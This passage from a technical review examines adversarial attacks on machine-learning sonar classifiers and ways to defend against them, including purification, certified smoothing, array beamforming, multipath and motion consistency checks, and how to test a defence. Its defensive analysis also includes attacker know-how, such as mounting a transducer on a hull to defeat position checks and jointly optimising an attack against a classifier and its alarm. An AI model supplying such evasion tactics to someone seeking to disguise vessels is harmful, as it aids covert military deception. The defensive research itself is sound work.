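None of these tests included a computed attack, and resistance to random noise is only weak evidence of resistance to one. Each spectrogram has about 360,000 values, and against a linear classifier with that many inputs, a computed change would be about 600 times as effective as a random change of equal size. The method could become a real defence if it replaced the random noise with the perturbation that raises the KL terms most.

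Another approach is to clean the input before classifying it. Diffusion purification adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a generative network, ideally along with the perturbation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that weak cleaning can leave the attack in place, while strong cleaning can destroy the evidence that the classifier needs. Ship noise would be difficult to clean this way because much of the evidence is itself a hiss. Radar researchers have tried filtering based on how targets scatter radio waves. *Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) reports over 90 per cent accuracy under weak perturbations and over 60 per cent under stronger ones.

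### Other meanings of "adversarial"

Several sonar papers use the word "adversarial" for training methods that have nothing to do with an attacker. AMTNet, the multi-task network that Xie and colleagues tested on ShipsEar in 2024, has one branch that identifies the ship and another that estimates the distance, water depth or wind speed. Training alternates between a stage in which both branches learn their tasks and a stage in which the second branch receives random labels. The random labels push the branches' shared layers to discard information about the recording conditions.

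Accuracy rose from 77.4 to as much as 81.0 per cent, a gain of only three clips in a test set of 84. The "opponent" is a part of the network trained to recognise the conditions, and it does not search for sounds that would make the ship branch fail.

*Training with Noise Adversarial Network* uses a network to estimate how much speckle-like noise to add inside a sonar-image detector during training. Despite its name, the noise network is not rewarded for fooling the detector, because the published loss adds the detector's errors with and without the noise, and training minimises the total. Together with a second source of noise, it raised mean average precision from 81.7 to 90.6 per cent. Under the heaviest speckle, the detector scored 87.3 per cent, compared with 29.2 per cent for the original. This is useful in bad conditions, but the test used random speckle rather than noise designed to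 fool the detector.

### Proving that no attack exists

A failed attack is weak evidence that a classifier is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Formal verification is an attempt to prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every input in a permitted set. This is easy to check for the toy classifier. If each input may change by up to 0.05, the cargo ship's score stays between 0.15 and 0.65, so no permitted change can make it negative. If each may change by up to 0.1, the score can fall to −0.1, and the proof fails.

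A neural network contains many units that switch on or off depending on the input, and a verifier may have to consider a huge number of combinations. Aubard and colleagues used only the PGD search in the verification program alpha-beta-CROWN, because a full proof for their detector would have taken too much computation. They counted a property as satisfied if PGD found no counterexample in two minutes, but state that this isn't a formal guarantee.

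Smaller networks are easier to verify formally. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) applied an exact verification method to networks that process sound step by step, using 100 noise recordings. The share of recordings whose classification was proven to hold fell steadily as the permitted change to the sound grew.

Even a complete proof of robustness may cover the wrong changes. Suppose the proof covers changes of up to 1 dB in each spectrogram cell. Halving the distance to a ship raises every cell by 6 dB under spherical spreading, and a surface reflection can lower a few cells by 40 dB. Both changes fall outside the proof, although the ship is the same. The proof also has to cover many grids of values that no sound, and therefore no real attacker, could produce.

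### Do certified defences fit acoustic channels?

*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* claims that certified defences assume bounded perturbations and that this assumption is invalid for complex acoustic channels. The survey gives no derivation or citation, but the claim can be checked numerically for randomised smoothing, a common type of certificate.

Smoothing adds fresh random noise to the input many times, classifies each copy and outputs the commonest answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the commonest answer has probability p, then no perturbation with a total size (the square root of its energy) below

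R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change that answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and equals 2.33 when p is 0.99.

The survey's objection is mostly wrong for an interferer. The hydrophone receives a waveform h₂ ∗ a(t) added to the other sound, whatever route it takes. The energy of this waveform can't exceed the emitted energy multiplied by the channel's highest power gain across all frequencies. A certificate for the waveform covers every added sound below its energy limit, including echoes, so the defender doesn't need to know the channel in detail.

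The certificate covers only perturbations that are too small. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so a perturbation with a typical sample value of b has a total size of √80,000 · b ≈ 283b. To cover it with p = 0.99, σ must be about 121b, so the added noise must be 42 dB louder than the attack. Guarding against an interferer 20 dB below the ship would therefore require noise 22 dB above the ship, which would mask almost everything except strong, steady tones. If the defender keeps the noise 20 dB below the ship, the certificate covers only attacks at least 62 dB below the ship.

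The objection is stronger for changes to the path that the ship's own sound takes. If a tone arrives half a cycle late, the difference from the original waveform is twice the size of the waveform itself, although the ship sounds the same. But a certificate can cover a range of settings for a known transformation, rather than changes to individual samples. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) does this for volume, the simplest effect of transmission loss. On one-second recordings, certified accuracy was 92 per cent for changes of up to 1 dB and 69 per cent for changes of up to 4 dB. Under spherical spreading, a ship's sound drops by 4 dB when the ship is about 1.6 times as far away.

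The method depends on two volume changes in a row amounting to a single volume change. Reflections do not combine as neatly, since passing a sound through two two-path channels produces four paths. Another option is to check a limited list of transformations one by one, as *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) does for image blurs of every possible size. A list of sonar channels would be far longer, and the proof would hold only for the channels on it.

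A certificate also covers only changes to the representation that receives the noise, such as the waveform or the spectrogram. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) found that smoothing the features can give better-looking results while certifying something different from smoothing the waveform. A certified limit on changes to spectrogram cells doesn't directly translate into a limit on an interferer's loudness.

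### Separating sounds by bearing

A hydrophone array can sometimes remove an attack before it reaches the classifier. An array of length L can separate two sources at wavelength λ if their bearings differ by roughly λ/L radians. For a 150-metre array at 1 kHz, the required difference is 0.01 radians, or 50 metres at a range of 5 kilometres. At 100 Hz, the sources must be 500 metres apart at the same range, so separation is hardest at the low frequencies where many machinery lines lie.

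Some of the interferer's sound leaks into a beam pointed at the ship. In a simple array with equally weighted hydrophones, the strongest leakage is about 13 dB below the main beam's response. An attack signal that reached the array 20 dB below the ship's sound would be at least about 33 dB below it in the beam's output. The interferer may also appear in its own beam as a second contact.

An interferer on the same bearing as the vessel defeats this check. A vertical array can help if the two sounds arrive at different vertical angles. *Underwater Noise Target Recognition Based on Sparse Adversarial Co-Training Model* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines recordings from such an array to recognise vessels with few labelled examples, but does not use them to find an interferer. No published study appears to have run a computed attack against an array.

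### Echoes as a trace of position

Reflections from the sea surface can show that two sounds came from different places, because direct and reflected sound cancel at frequencies whose spacing depends on the source's depth and distance. For a hydrophone 100 metres down, the spacing is about 7,500 Hz for a propeller 5 metres down and 5 kilometres away, and about 77 Hz for an interferer 50 metres down and 500 metres away. If both patterns appear in what seems to be a single contact, there are probably two sources.

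An analyst should look for the second pattern in cells where the ship is quiet, because even a faint attack can dominate there. Waves can blur the pattern, and an attack made of a few narrow tones may not show it at all.

Some networks already extract information about depth. AMTNet's second branch sorted clips into three water-depth classes with 91 per cent accuracy, even after training meant to suppress that information, though it may have recognised recording sites as well as depth. *Surface and underwater target classification under limited sample* (2025) used the vertical structure of the sound field to distinguish surface vessels from submerged ones. If a contact is labelled "trawler" but its sound appears to come from 80 metres down, the label would need checking.

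The closest test against a deliberate deceiver involves underwater modems. *Physical Layer Authentication via Underwater Acoustic Multipath Channel Crafting*, by Eccher and Casari, relies on two modems measuring nearly the same echoes in both directions. The sender distorts its message according to the delays and strengths of those echoes. The receiver can predict the distortion, while an impostor elsewhere measures different echoes and gets the distortion wrong. In simulations of San Diego Bay, the errors for the real sender and the impostor barely overlapped, and the impostor did little better even within 15 metres of the sender.

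A passive sonar can't use this method, because a target vessel won't cooperate and the sonar doesn't know what sound it originally made. (The drone that recovers an attack signal by delaying its own rotors has a similar advantage over a passive listener.)

### Movement and consistency over time

A real vessel moves smoothly, and its bearing and the frequencies of its tones should change to match. A ship that passes a hydrophone at 5 metres a second, coming within 1 kilometre, changes bearing by almost 0.3 degrees a second at its closest point. Its 100 Hz tone drops by about 0.7 Hz over the whole passage. Tones from a stationary interferer stay at the same frequency. Checking for these changes can expose a fixed interferer or a decoy that plays a recording made at the wrong speed.

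*Active Localization of Close-range Adversarial Acoustic Sources for Underwater Data Center Surveillance* describes a system that tracks a hostile source with one fixed hydrophone and one carried by a robot. A filter combines the differences in the sound's arrival time and frequency at the two hydrophones. In most scenarios, the system succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, with errors below a metre. The team also ran field trials. But the source was close and played loud tones to shake storage equipment. An interferer much quieter than the ship beside it would be harder to track.

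A defender can also compare the classifier's answers over time, for example by taking a majority vote. Suppose an attack has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each five-second clip, independently of the others. The chance that it fools more than half of the 12 clips in a minute is only about 4 per cent. If its chance of fooling each clip is 70 per cent, that figure rises to 88 per cent, so the vote helps the attacker. However, clips of the same ship under the same repeating signal aren't independent, and a universal perturbation may fool nearly all of them.

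An attacker who wants to disguise their own vessel can mount the transducer on its hull, close to the propeller. The transducer's bearing, depth and movement then match the vessel's almost exactly, so checks that compare them become much weaker.

### Second classifiers and human operators

A second network can help expose an attack if it makes different mistakes from the first. Hunter combined three networks, but to improve recognition rather than to resist attacks. In the transfer tests by Tian and colleagues, a perturbation computed on a waveform network seldom fooled a spectrogram network, so two such networks would often disagree under attack. However, a perturbation computed against both networks usually fooled both.

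Disagreement between classifiers can also cause false alarms. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 20 per cent of contacts without any attack, and ship classifiers are much less accurate than that when tested on unfamiliar ships.

Sensors that don't use sound offer a more independent check. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* proposes comparing acoustic, optical and magnetic readings as a direction for research. An acoustic perturbation doesn't alter a ship's magnetic field, but magnetic and optical sensors work only at fairly short range.

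A human operator may notice that the network's answer doesn't fit the tones on a LOFAR display or the blade rate on a DEMON display. This works only if the operator studies the displays before seeing the network's answer, or at least without relying on it. Explanations of the network's answer may not help much because, according to the same survey, methods that highlight influential parts of the input give noisy, unreliable results for underwater sound.

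Human review is better suited to catching false contacts than hidden vessels. If a crew examines only the contacts that the network labels "submarine", it won't review a submarine labelled "background". Checking a random sample of the dismissed contacts would help, but it would take up the crew's time. Neither the spectrogram attack nor the simulated submarine attack was tested with sonar operators.

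### How to test a defence

The attacker in the test has to know the defence. If the sonar uses an alarm as well as a classifier, the attacker should try to fool both, for example by solving

maximise L(f(x + d), y) − λ · A(x + d)

where A is the alarm's score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding it. An attack computed without the second term shows only what happens when the defence comes as a surprise.

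Complicated defences can look strong because the attack program fails to calculate a useful gradient. Diffusion purification, for instance, runs many cleaning steps, and calculating the gradient through all of them takes a lot of computation. *NADD* (2026), a defence of this kind, uses fewer steps, so testers can attack the whole process. Testers should also increase the permitted perturbation until accuracy collapses, to check that the attack program works.

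Tests of a defence should also hold the attacker to the physical limits of working at sea. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* urges designers of autonomous sensors to consider attackers who have only physical access. For passive sonar, the test should limit the interferer's source level and frequency band, and the attacker shouldn't know the noise or the clip's starting time in advance. The acoustic channels should differ from those used in training. A separate test that gives the attacker unrestricted access to the files is still useful as a worst case, but a defence that fails it may be good enough against an interferer.

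Finally, the results should show how much the defence harms performance when nobody is attacking. For a classifier, they should include accuracy with and without the defence on clean recordings of ships it hasn't trained on. For an alarm, they should include the number of false alarms over a realistic period. A sonar that classifies one contact every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, so an alarm that goes off falsely on 1 per cent of them would interrupt the crew about 173 times a day.
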